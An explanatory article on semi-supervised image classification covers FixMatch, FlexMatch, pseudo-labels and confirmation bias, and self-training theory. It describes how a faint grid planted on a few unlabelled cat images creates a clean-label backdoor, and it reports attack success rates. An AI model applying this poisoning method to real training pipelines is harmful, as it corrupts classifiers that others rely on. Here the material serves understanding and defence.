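# Shortcut learning from injected patterns in semi-supervised training with pseudo-labels

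## What are pseudo-labels, consistency regularisation and shortcuts?

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. It is used because labels are harder to get than images. A hospital can store thousands of scans, but a specialist has to examine each one to label it with a diagnosis. In most current methods, the model supplies the missing labels during training. It predicts a class for an unlabelled image, and if the prediction is confident enough, the method treats that class as if a person had assigned it.

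Suppose someone wants to train a classifier to sort small photographs into ten classes, including cats and ships. They have 50,000 photographs, of which 250 are labelled. Among the unlabelled photographs, 100 pictures of cats carry a faint grid. After training, the classifier handles ordinary photographs about as well as it would have without those 100, but if the grid is added to a photograph of a ship, it classifies the ship as a cat. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, produced this result with a grid pattern on four standard image collections and five training algorithms. They put the pattern on 0.2% of the training images, or 100 in 50,000. In most combinations of collection and algorithm, the trained model assigned more than 80% of the gridded test images from other classes to the class the researchers had chosen.

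A set of 100 images can matter that much because of how the training procedure uses unlabelled images.

### Training without labels

The labelled set holds images together with classes that people assigned to them; the unlabelled set holds images alone. Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from their targets. In semi-supervised learning the loss has two parts:

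L = L_labelled + λ L_unlabelled

The first part is almost always cross-entropy. When the target is a single class, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that class, so it is 0 at a probability of 1, about 0.69 at 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01. The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled images count. Algorithms differ mostly in the second part, because an unlabelled image has no target and the algorithm has to use a substitute.

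A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used in place of a missing label. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) traces the first use of pseudo-labels in deep learning for images to a 2013 paper by Dong-Hyun Lee, though the underlying idea of self-training is decades older. The most probable class becomes the pseudo-label if its probability passes a confidence threshold. Otherwise, the training step ignores the image. Training on these labels pushes predictions towards certainty, which moves the boundary between classes away from regions where many images lie. This helps if images of the same class cluster together.

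Pseudo-labelling on its own does not help very much. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) measured an error rate of about 50% for plain pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 labels. This is partly because the model has little to learn from an answer it already gives. If the threshold is 0.95 and the model trains on the same view of the image that it has just labelled, the loss on that image cannot exceed −ln 0.95, or about 0.05.

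Consistency regularisation instead assumes that a small alteration, such as mirroring, does not change what an image shows. In its simplest form, the method randomly alters one unlabelled image twice, runs both versions through the model and penalises the squared difference between the two predictions. By itself it is no better than pseudo-labelling. The Π-Model, an early method of this kind, had an error rate of about 54% in the same comparison. FixMatch combines the two ideas and reduced the error rate to about 5%.

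### The FixMatch loss

FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabelled image. Weak augmentation flips the image at random and shifts it by up to an eighth of its width or height. Strong augmentation applies randomly chosen heavy distortions and then masks out a region. The model labels the weak version and trains on the strong one:

L_unlabelled = (1/N) Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p)

The sum runs over the N unlabelled images in the batch. For each image, q is the model's predicted class probabilities for the weakly augmented view, and the pseudo-label q̂ is the most probable class. The bracketed term is 1 if the highest probability reaches the confidence threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The last term, H(q̂, p), is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and p, the model's prediction for the strongly augmented view. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1 on every dataset except the much larger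 ImageNet, and each training step used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.

For example, suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for the weak view of an unlabelled photograph. This is above the 0.95 threshold, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. For the strong view, with the colours distorted and a patch missing, the model gives "cat" only 0.60. The loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51, ten times the maximum possible with plain pseudo-labelling, and the update raises the probability of "cat" for the distorted version. If the model had given "cat" 0.93 for the weak view, the photograph would have contributed nothing at this step. It might still contribute later, since the model labels each image afresh every time it comes up.

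This calculation doesn't use the true class. If the photograph shows a dog, the loss is still 0.51 and the update pushes just as hard towards "cat". The tendency of such mistakes to reinforce themselves is called confirmation bias. Pseudo-labels are tested only for confidence, which also comes from the classifier being trained. Later methods mostly refine this test, but *ReCalMatch* (2026) points out that they still threshold or reweight pseudo-labels with statistics of the same visual classifier.

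The factor 1/N divides the unlabelled part of the loss by the number of all images in the batch, including those that the threshold rejects. Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so this part of the loss starts small and grows as the model becomes more confident. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) instead divides by the number of images that pass. If 10 images out of 448 pass, each then counts almost 45 times as much. Two experiments that both report results for "FixMatch" may therefore differ in how strongly the first few pseudo-labels influence the model.

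Sohn and colleagues tested how much the gap between the weak and strong views matters, using a single selection of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. With strong augmentation for both views, training diverged early. When the pseudo-labels came from unaltered images instead of weakly augmented ones, the model overfitted to them. With weak augmentation for both views, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above chance for ten classes. A low confidence threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, while raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm, which suggests that a few reliable pseudo-labels are more useful than many doubtful ones. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one selection of labels, but noise is unlikely to explain the fall to 12%.

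### The other algorithms, and what people use now

Shejwalkar's experiments covered FixMatch and four relatives, which differ from it as follows.

- MixMatch, by Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), averages the predictions for several weakly augmented copies, sharpens the average into a soft label (a set of probabilities in place of one class), blends images with one another and penalises squared error, with neither a threshold nor a strong view.
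- UDA, short for Unsupervised Data Augmentation, has the weak view, the strong view and the threshold, but trains on a sharpened soft label.
- ReMixMatch also labels the weak view and trains on strong ones, but it uses sharpened soft labels without a threshold, pulls the overall mix of predicted classes towards that of the labelled set and adds a loss based on rotated images.
- FlexMatch, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), keeps the FixMatch loss but gives each class its own threshold, lower for classes in which few predictions have so far reached 0.95.

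These methods are old for machine learning, but they are still used. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (David and Weinshall, 2026) calls pseudo-labelling with consistency regularisation the dominant paradigm, but finds that it breaks down when there are very few labels. With one label per class on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a later method of this kind called FreeMatch reached only 9.8% accuracy. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write semi-supervised training programs and compared them with two standard deep-learning methods, FixMatch and SoftMatch, which weights pseudo-labels by confidence. In applied work, *μMatch* (2026) trains on electron-microscope images with FixMatch and two related methods. Because labelled footage is scarce, *CatchMonitor* (2026) relies on consistency regularisation to measure how much fish a vessel discards.

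In 2020, training usually started from random parameters, but now it often starts from a large pretrained vision model. In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) freeze such a model and train only small added modules, but they still take labels from the weak view and train on the strong one. It is less clear whether the unlabelled images help in this set-up. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch.

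The results of Lin and colleagues are just as mixed. FixMatch beat labelled-only training in four of their twelve settings. On remote-sensing images with two labels per class, it scored 81.6% against 71.0% for labelled-only training, but on retinal scans with 40 labels per class it scored 34.9% against 50.7%. So on some tasks a developer could drop the unlabelled images, and any pattern hidden in them, without losing accuracy, but on others doing so would lose a lot of accuracy.

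### Shortcuts and injected patterns

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach, because they had learned to rely partly on the grass. It also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but much worse on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

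They also isolated shortcut learning in a toy case. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing once the positions changed. It had learned to use position, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules fit the training images and any test images from the same source perfectly, so an ordinary test score cannot reveal which one the network learned.

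An injected pattern is a fixed visual pattern that someone has superimposed on some training images, like the grid on the cats. Security researchers call the pattern a trigger and the learned association a backdoor. A patterned image is one that carries the pattern, and the target class is the class the model learns to associate with the pattern.

This shortcut is unusual because the grid does not appear in ordinary test photographs, whereas grass does and raises the score of a classifier that relies on it. When the grid is absent, the classifier sorts photographs by their content and scores well, so its association with the grid shows only when it is given a patterned image. Geirhos's remedy of testing on systematically different data would expose the association only if the tester happened to include the right pattern.

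In ordinary supervised training, an attacker can add the pattern to pictures of ships and change their labels to "cat". This is called dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who checks the labels can catch it. Clean-label poisoning adds the pattern only to images that truly belong to the target class, so the labels are correct. Unlabelled data has no labels to falsify, but the attacker can still choose which images to add the pattern to. If those images are real cats, a model that is learning its task properly will come to label them "cat", and this correct pseudo-label ties the pattern to the class. As Connor and Emanuele stress, the attacker controls only the content of the image. The label comes from the network, may change during training and counts only when the network is confident.

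Because the association is invisible on ordinary images, researchers report two measures:

- Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the pattern.
- Attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the pattern is added.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. If the target class is "cat", the attack success rate is the share of the 9,000 other images that the model classifies as cats once the grid is added. If it classifies 7,200 of them as cats, the rate is 80%. Cat images are excluded because "cat" is the correct label for them. A model trained without the grid still makes some mistakes. If it has 95% clean accuracy and its errors fall evenly over the classes, it will classify about 50 of the 9,000 images as cats, a rate of 0.6%.

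Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little separately. A model that answers "cat" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy of 10% makes the failure obvious. An attack matters when its success rate is high and clean accuracy stays close to that of a model trained without the patterned images.

### Why people seldom inspect unlabelled data

The simplest reason is that inspecting an image takes about as much work as labelling it. Someone who has looked at a photograph long enough to vouch for it could have labelled it "cat" in the same time, and semi-supervised learning exists to avoid that work. In the opening example, a careful person can go through the 250 labelled images in an afternoon, but the other 49,750 were left unlabelled because nobody wanted to go through them.

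Unlabelled images also tend to come from less trusted sources. For their experiments, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume images scraped from the internet, and Connor and Emanuele assume a user who turns to such sources after running short of labelled data. These assumptions are natural for a method whose appeal is cheap data. Developers also expect the unlabelled set to be somewhat messy. STL-10, another standard collection, includes 100,000 unlabelled images, some of which belong to none of its ten classes, and researchers regard this as a realistic feature of the test.

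Even a reviewer who looked at the images might miss the poisoning, because reviewers usually check whether a training image shows what it should. Under clean-label poisoning, a cat image with the pattern added still shows a cat. The reviewer would have to notice the faint grid, which appears on roughly one image in 500, and see a reason to object to it.

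## How does training on its own labels change what a model learns?

When a model labels a photograph of a dog "cat" and trains on that label, nothing in the loss on that image corrects the mistake. Each update makes "cat" more probable for that photograph and for others like it, so they are more likely to pass the confidence threshold next time.

FixMatch relabels an image each time it appears in training, so a mistake can still be corrected, though each repetition makes that less likely. Many other pseudo-labelling methods never revise a pseudo-label once the image has joined the training set, as Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024) point out in *You can't handle the (dirty) truth*.

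The correction has to come from other images, either labelled ones or similar unlabelled ones with the right pseudo-label. Labelled images can be mislabelled too, and Seedat and colleagues cite estimates of up to 10% label errors in widely used benchmarks. A common test setting has only four labels per class, so one wrong label affects a quarter of the labelled examples for its class, and the model passes the error on to the unlabelled images.

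### How much damage the feedback does

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this with a simple method without a confidence threshold or strongly augmented views. A 13-layer network first trained on only the labelled images for ten epochs (passes through the data). After that, the network's predicted probabilities for each unlabelled image served as its soft label, updated after every epoch. Two extra loss terms pushed the predictions towards certainty and towards equal use of all classes.

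They tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% ship has the target "0.7 cat, 0.3 ship". The network is therefore rarely trained to be completely certain. The second remedy puts at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. Without it, a run with 500 labels among 50,000 images has about one labelled image per batch, and the network generates the other 99 targets. The table gives the share of held-out images that the network misclassified.

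| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 500 labels, the plain version misclassified more than half the images. Training on the labelled images alone gave a test error of about 44%, but that set-up used dropout (switching off random units during training) and extra augmentation, so the two results can't be compared firmly. Even so, the pseudo-labels may well have increased the error. With 4,000 labels the feedback was much less damaging, presumably because the first pseudo-labels were mostly right.

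More labelled images per batch did not always help. With mixup and 500 labels, the error was 13.1% when each batch had at least 8 labelled images and 19.4% when it had at least 64, a minimum that leaves little room for unlabelled images.

Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was of its wrong predictions. Under plain pseudo-labelling, this certainty rose sharply during training, and both remedies reduced it. But it is only a rough guide to the damage. With 500 labels, adding the minimum to mixup lowered this certainty only slightly but cut the error from 32.1% to 13.7%.

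I would not read the table as a general recipe, because the same two remedies left an error of 29.5% on a different network, a small Wide ResNet. Light dropout reduced the error to 14.1%, but with heavier dropout it was 30.6%.

The harm also varies by class. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, trained MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class and tracked accuracy for each class. Accuracy on automobiles started high and kept rising, while accuracy on dogs started low and stayed there. When five of the classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell below its starting level. They argue that a class with accurate early predictions gets good pseudo-labels and improves further, while in a weak class, consistency regularisation trains the model to give the same wrong answer for altered copies of an image.

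### Which images enter training

A confidence threshold limits the feedback by keeping out doubtful labels, but it also determines which images the model trains on. The first images to pass a threshold of 0.95 are the ones that most resemble what the model has already learned from the labelled set. Some methods make this order explicit, including one described by Kage and colleagues that ranks the unlabelled images by confidence, accepts only the top share in each round and continues until every image has a pseudo-label.

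With a fixed threshold, a difficult class can contribute almost nothing for a long time. FlexMatch therefore lowers the bar for such classes. It counts how many unlabelled images have a prediction above 0.95 for each class and divides by the count for the leading class. If the result is β, the class's threshold is

0.95 × β / (2 − β)

Suppose that nearly all the unlabelled images have passed 0.95 at some point, 5,000 of them as ships, the most of any class, and 2,500 as cats. The threshold for ships stays at 0.95. For cats, β is 0.5, so their threshold drops to about 0.32. A photograph with probabilities of 0.35 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" now enters training as a cat, and its pseudo-label carries the same weight as one with a probability of 0.99.

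FlexMatch does better than FixMatch on some datasets and worse on others. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 39.9% for FlexMatch and 46.4% for FixMatch. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, FlexMatch had the higher error, at 8.2% against FixMatch's 3.8% with 40 labels and 6.7% against 2.0% with 1,000. FlexMatch measures how difficult a class is by counting the model's confident predictions for it, which is a fair measure only when the classes are about equally common. House numbers contain many more ones than nines, so FlexMatch may treat a rare digit as a difficult one and accept poor pseudo-labels for it.

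Distribution alignment, which ReMixMatch uses, changes the predictions instead of the threshold. It multiplies each class's probability by how common the class should be, divided by how common it has been in recent predictions, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model has been predicting "cat" twice as often as it should and "dog" at the right rate. An image predicted as 0.96 cat and 0.04 dog then becomes about 0.92 cat and 0.08 dog. In a method that also had a threshold of 0.95, that image would no longer be used for training.

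The class-balance term in Arazo's experiments has a similar purpose. It discourages the model from putting nearly every example in a few classes, which can otherwise result from training it to be certain. With 500 labels, a strong push towards certainty and a weak push towards balance gave an error of 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. When both were strong, the error was 23%.

### Confidence on images that do not belong

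Using a threshold also assumes that a confident prediction is probably correct. Menon and Chapman (2022), in *Semi-supervised Contrastive Outlier removal for Pseudo Expectation Maximization (SCOPE)*, explain why this can fail for unusual images. A classifier estimates the probability of each class given the image, and these probabilities always sum to 1. It doesn't estimate how likely the image itself is. An image unlike any in the training data can still lie far from the boundary between two classes and get a high probability for one of them.

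Their method adds an image to the training set only if it resembles enough images already there with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 2.3% of the admitted pseudo-labels were wrong when the filter required one similar neighbour, and just under 1% when it required six. They do not report the error rate for an ordinary confidence threshold, so these figures do not show how many errors the filter itself prevented.

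Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, tested the problem on a larger scale. They used 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then added images from six other sources until these made up between 10% and 50% of the unlabelled set. They trained FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and DS3L, which weights images by their similarity to class centres, with five random seeds per setting. Besides test accuracy, they recorded several internal measures:

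- how uncertain the predictions on unlabelled images were;
- how unevenly those predictions were spread over the classes (0 means evenly, and the maximum for ten classes is 2.3);
- how far the model's outputs for pseudo-labelled images lay from those for labelled images of the same class;
- whether the labelled and unlabelled losses pushed the final layer in the same direction.

They also recorded how often foreign images passed the threshold relative to CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results when half the unlabelled images were foreign. The last two columns are for FixMatch.

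| Added images | FixMatch accuracy | FlexMatch accuracy | Class concentration | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% | 0.14 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 0.23 | 2.2% |
| STL-10 | 63.4% | 68.4% | 0.15 | 2.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5% | 69.4% | 0.55 | 2.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 67.8% | 70.5% | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| Random noise | 69.0% | 71.0% | 0.48 | 1.1% |

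The sixth source, photographs of textures, was large enough only for the 10% setting, where it did not measurably harm FixMatch. Accuracy typically varied by two to six percentage points between seeds, so the small differences in the table mean little. The losses from CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are large enough to take seriously. Both datasets, like CIFAR-10, contain photographs of objects and animals.

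Chen and colleagues argue that test accuracy hides a deterioration inside the model, and their main evidence is class concentration. Adding house numbers almost quadrupled this measure but lowered FixMatch's accuracy by less than one point. However, they computed it over all unlabelled images, including the house numbers and the images that the threshold rejected. If the model spread its predictions for the CIFAR-10 half evenly across the classes and labelled every house number "ship", the measure would be about 0.63, even if no house number ever entered training. The observed 0.55 could therefore come entirely from how the model classifies house numbers, with no change in how it classifies CIFAR-10 images.

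The study also never measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, so it does not establish when confidence stopped indicating correctness. The pass rates are the closest substitute, but they do not explain the losses. In the table, house numbers passed slightly more often than CIFAR-100 images but did far less damage. The rate for STL-10 is also surprisingly low. Nine of its ten labelled classes occur in CIFAR-10, so one would expect the model to be confident about many of its images, and often correct.

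Chen's training runs were also short, at 51,200 steps compared with the roughly one million that Zhang and colleagues used. FixMatch reached 92.5% with 40 labels in Zhang's comparison, so Chen's models were far from fully trained. The safest interpretation is that foreign images do more harm when they resemble the task, though Chen's study does not establish why.

### What strong augmentation rewards

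FixMatch trains a model to give a heavily altered copy of an image (the strong view) the same label it gave a lightly altered copy (the weak view). Only features that survive the heavy alterations help it do this. Suppose a model recognises lemons mainly by their yellow colour. The weak view keeps the colour, so the pseudo-label is "lemon". If the strong view distorts the colour, the model can lower its loss only by using another feature, such as shape. Choosing the augmentations therefore also means choosing, perhaps unintentionally, which features the model learns to use.

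Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, proved a version of this for a three-layer network. They assume each class has two features, either of which can identify it, as wheels or headlights might identify a car. Most images show both features, and a few show only one. They also assume many classes, far more unlabelled than labelled images, and strong augmentation that sometimes removes one of the features.

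Training then has two phases. Early on, few predictions pass the threshold, so the network learns mostly from labelled images and picks up one feature per class, such as wheels. That feature is enough to fit the images that show both features, and ordinary supervised training learns no further features. The resulting network correctly classifies only about half of the test images that show a single feature.

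In the second phase, the network confidently labels unlabelled cars by their wheels. Strong augmentation hides the wheels in some of these images, leaving headlights and the correct label "car". If augmentation removes one feature from 40% of the images that show both, and that feature is the wheels half the time, then 20% of those images show only headlights. The network already classifies the others correctly, so they add little to the loss. It therefore learns to recognise headlights too, and its test error falls almost to zero.

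Experiments by Li and colleagues fit this account. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, they varied the size of the square that strong augmentation masks out of each 32 × 32 image. FixMatch's accuracy rose from 48.7% with a square 4 pixels wide to 55.2% with one 16 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. They then placed the mask over the region that contributed most to the network's prediction. This raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the small square, to 52.7%, but by only 0.6 points with the large one, to 55.8%, as one would expect if a large random mask already hides the learned features often enough.

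Li and colleagues assume that every feature worth learning really belongs to its class, but the mechanism does not depend on this. It strengthens any feature that remains visible in the strong view and regularly accompanies the pseudo-label, so it could also strengthen a shortcut. If a grid appears only on cats, hiding a cat's ears could teach the network to recognize cats by the grid, just as hiding a car's wheels teaches it to recognize cars by their headlights. This extends their argument to a case they did not study.

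### When self-training corrects its mistakes

Despite the feedback, a model trained on pseudo-labels often ends up more accurate than the model that produced them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that this happens under certain conditions. In their set-up, one classifier labels all the unlabelled images once. A second classifier then learns to match those labels while giving the same answer for altered versions of each image.

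The proof treats two images as neighbours if some alteration of one comes very close to some alteration of the other. It needs two assumptions about the data:

- Expansion: any small set of images from one class, together with all its neighbours in that class, is at least c times as large as the set itself (or covers the whole class).
- Separation: altering an image changes its true class, or brings it very close to another class, for at most a tiny share μ of images.

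Suppose also that the first classifier mislabels less than a third of every class and that c is greater than 3. Then the best solution for the second classifier satisfies

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (error of the first classifier) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the first classifier's error on its worst class. If the expansion factor is 6, μ is 0.1%, and the first classifier mislabels 10% of every class, the second classifier's error is at most about 4.2%. If c is just above 3, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

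Suppose the second classifier repeats a large group of the first one's mistakes. To be consistent, it must also give the wrong answer on the neighbours of those images. Expansion guarantees that many of these neighbours had correct pseudo-labels. Repeating the mistakes therefore creates more disagreements with the pseudo-labels than correcting them would, so training favours the correct labels.

This also suggests why stronger augmentation helps, since it gives each image more neighbours. But augmentation that is too strong can violate separation. For example, rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn makes it a neighbour of the 9s.

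The theorem's conditions exclude some of the cases where correction is most needed. The theorem does not cover classes with more than a third of their pseudo-labels wrong, which may include the dogs in Zhu's experiment, or the feedback in FixMatch, where the labels change as the model trains. Expansion is also hard to check, because it concerns all the images that could occur and does not hold within a finite training set, whose images lie too far apart. Wei and colleagues illustrated it with pictures from an image generator.

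Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the average error on images like those in the unlabelled set. In the opening example, that set contains cats with a grid but no ships with one. The second classifier could call every gridded ship a cat without increasing that average error.

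## When does unlabelled data weaken a shortcut, and when does it strengthen one?

Many shortcuts come from how people collected the images, without anyone planting them. Cows mostly stand on grass, and in a set of celebrity portraits most of the blond people are women. A classifier trained on a few hundred such photographs may learn to use the background or hair colour as a cue for the class. Training on unlabelled photographs can then weaken or strengthen its reliance on that cue, depending on how often the cue agrees with the pseudo-labels.

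For example, a classifier might first learn to distinguish cows from camels using labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The unlabelled set contains equal numbers of the two animals, and the background is independent of the animal, so half the photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. If the classifier's errors are also independent of the background, the background and pseudo-label agree in 50% of the photographs, whatever the error rate.

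When a classifier has learned the cue, its errors depend on the background. Suppose background and animal match in half of the unlabelled photographs, and the classifier labels all of these correctly but follows the background in 40% of the others. Background and pseudo-label then agree in all of the matching half and 40% of the other half, or 70% overall. If instead the unlabelled cows always stand on grass and the camels on sand, and 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong regardless of background, then background and pseudo-label agree in 90% of the photographs.

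| Background in the unlabelled set | Pseudo-labels | Agree with background | Agree with animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the animal | 10% wrong, regardless of background | 50% | 90% |
| Independent of the animal | Follow the background in 40% of conflicts | 70% | 80% |
| Independent of the animal | Follow the background in 60% of conflicts | 80% | 70% |
| Always matches the animal | 10% wrong, regardless of background | 90% | 90% |

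At 40%, the animal still predicts the pseudo-labels better than the background does, so the classifier can lower its loss by relying more on the animal. Its next pseudo-labels then follow the background less often, which weakens the shortcut further. At 60%, the background is the better predictor, and the same feedback strengthens the shortcut. When the background always matches the animal, both predict the pseudo-labels equally well, so training on the data doesn't favour the animal.

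### A proof that self-training can drop a cue

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that the weakening can continue until almost nothing of the cue is left. Their classifier computes a score from two groups of features:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The features x₁ describe the content (the animal) and x₂ the cue (the background). In the labelled data, both correlate with the class. In the unlabelled data, the two classes are equally common, and x₂ is normally distributed around zero, independently of both content and class. The algorithm has no information about which features are content and which are cue.

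Training starts from a classifier fitted to the labelled data. At each step, the algorithm labels every unlabelled example with the current classifier, takes one small gradient step on those labels and rescales the weights to a total length of 1. There is no confidence threshold and no augmentation. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to lowering the average of

exp(−|score|)

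which is small when the scores lie far from zero, that is, when the classifier is confident. Nothing in this loss penalises the cue weights w₂ directly.

The cue's weights, w₂, shrink anyway because an irrelevant cue adds noise to the scores. If an example's content alone gives a score of 3, the loss without the cue is exp(−3), or 0.050. If the cue shifts that score up or down by 1 with equal probability, the expected loss is the average of exp(−2) and exp(−4), or 0.077. A downward shift raises the loss more than an upward shift lowers it, so the classifier can reduce its loss on this example by shrinking w₂.

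An example whose content gives a score of 0 has the opposite effect. Its loss is 1 without the cue and 0.37 with it, since a shift in either direction makes the prediction more confident. Such examples enlarge w₂, and the proof has to ensure that the confident examples outweigh them. It does so with two assumptions:

- The content features form clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow. Some classifier that uses only the content separates the classes with a small loss.
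- The starting classifier puts a weight of length at least 1/2 on the content, the cue shifts its scores only a little, and its own loss on the unlabelled data is small.

Under these assumptions, each step shrinks w₂ and leaves a classifier that still meets the conditions, so the argument applies again at the next step. The length of w₂ falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite unlabelled set, the proof requires a number of examples that grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the remaining reliance on the cue takes 16 times as many examples.

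This result concerns only the cue weights and doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy. For a simpler case, in which the content is a single number with a normal distribution in each class, Chen and colleagues also proved that the classifier converges to the most accurate one possible if its starting error is below a certain bound.

Two counterexamples show why the assumptions are necessary. If the starting classifier ignores the content, every example has a content score of 0 and w₂ only grows. The second starts with an accurate classifier and a small loss, but nearly all its examples have extreme scores and a few are near zero. At a content score of 10, the same shift of 1 up or down raises the loss by only about 0.000025, so a single example at zero outweighs more than 25,000 of these, compared with about 23 examples at a score of 3. Moderately confident examples are therefore the ones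 that remove the cue, and the requirement that clusters not be too narrow guarantees enough of them.

### How good the starting classifier has to be

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on nonlinear neural networks and on images in which the cue is not a separate input. In one test, the network classified celebrity portraits from CelebA by gender. Hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled images but not in the unlabelled ones. Self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88% on images like the unlabelled ones. Most of the errors it corrected had come from relying on hair colour.

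In the other tests, which used coloured handwritten digits, a small increase in how often colour matched the digit reversed the effect of self-training. When colour matched in 95% of the labelled images, self-training raised the starting network's accuracy from 82% to 91%. When it matched in 97%, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

The cow example gives no reason to expect that loss. If each of the ten digits had its own colour, colour and digit conflicted in about 90% of the unlabelled images, and a network with 72% accuracy mislabelled at most 31% of those. The digit therefore still matched the pseudo-labels far more often than the colour did. Counting agreements shows the direction of the feedback in a simple case, but it doesn't give a safe threshold for a real network.

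Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism as well as the accuracy on a version with two classes, digits 0–4 and 5–9. They recoloured each test image and compared its scores before and after self-training. For 9,251 of 10,000 images, the average score across colours kept its sign, moved away from zero and varied less with colour, as the theory predicts. Self-training corrected 349 predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong.

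One remedy is to improve the initial classifier before any pseudo-labelling. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar model in which the cue predicts the class perfectly in the labelled data and is easier to learn than the content. Self-training from a classifier fitted to those labels can fail, so they begin with contrastive pretraining. This uses no labels and trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. In their model, it strengthens the content relative to the cue. A classifier built on the resulting features still relies on the cue somewhat, but little enough for self-training to remove that reliance.

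They then compared the methods on eight image collections, using FixMatch for self-training and taking the labelled and unlabelled images from different sources. Average accuracy on the unlabelled source was 48.9% with labelled training alone, 57.0% with FixMatch, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining and 67.6% with both. When labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source, adding FixMatch after pretraining raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

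These averages fit the theory, but the collections differ in many ways, and no single known cue separates the sources. The gains could come from better recognition of the new images in general. Starting accuracy was also a poor predictor of FixMatch's gains. Officehome and Visda both started low, but FixMatch raised accuracy from 9.5% to 10.5% on Officehome and from 20.9% to 38.0% on Visda.

### When the pseudo-labels never change

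Chen's algorithm relabels the data after every step, so each small improvement in the classifier also improves its next labels. Methods that never revise a pseudo-label lose this benefit. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this case using a weaker model (the teacher) to label images for a stronger pretrained model (the student). They varied the share of minority images, which lack the usual pairing of cue and class, separately in the labelled and unlabelled data.

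Their theory covers the prediction of a number, with very large training sets. In the simplest case, the student represents the cue in a way unrelated to the teacher's. The part of each model's error that comes from the cue is then

- teacher: K × (t − l)²
- student: K × (u − l)²

where l, u and t are the minority's shares in the labelled, unlabelled and test data, and K is the same constant for both. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the labelled data and 50% of the test data. The teacher's error from the cue is 0.20 K. If the unlabelled data also has a 5% minority, the student's is zero. If the unlabelled data is balanced, the student's is 0.20 K, as large as the teacher's.

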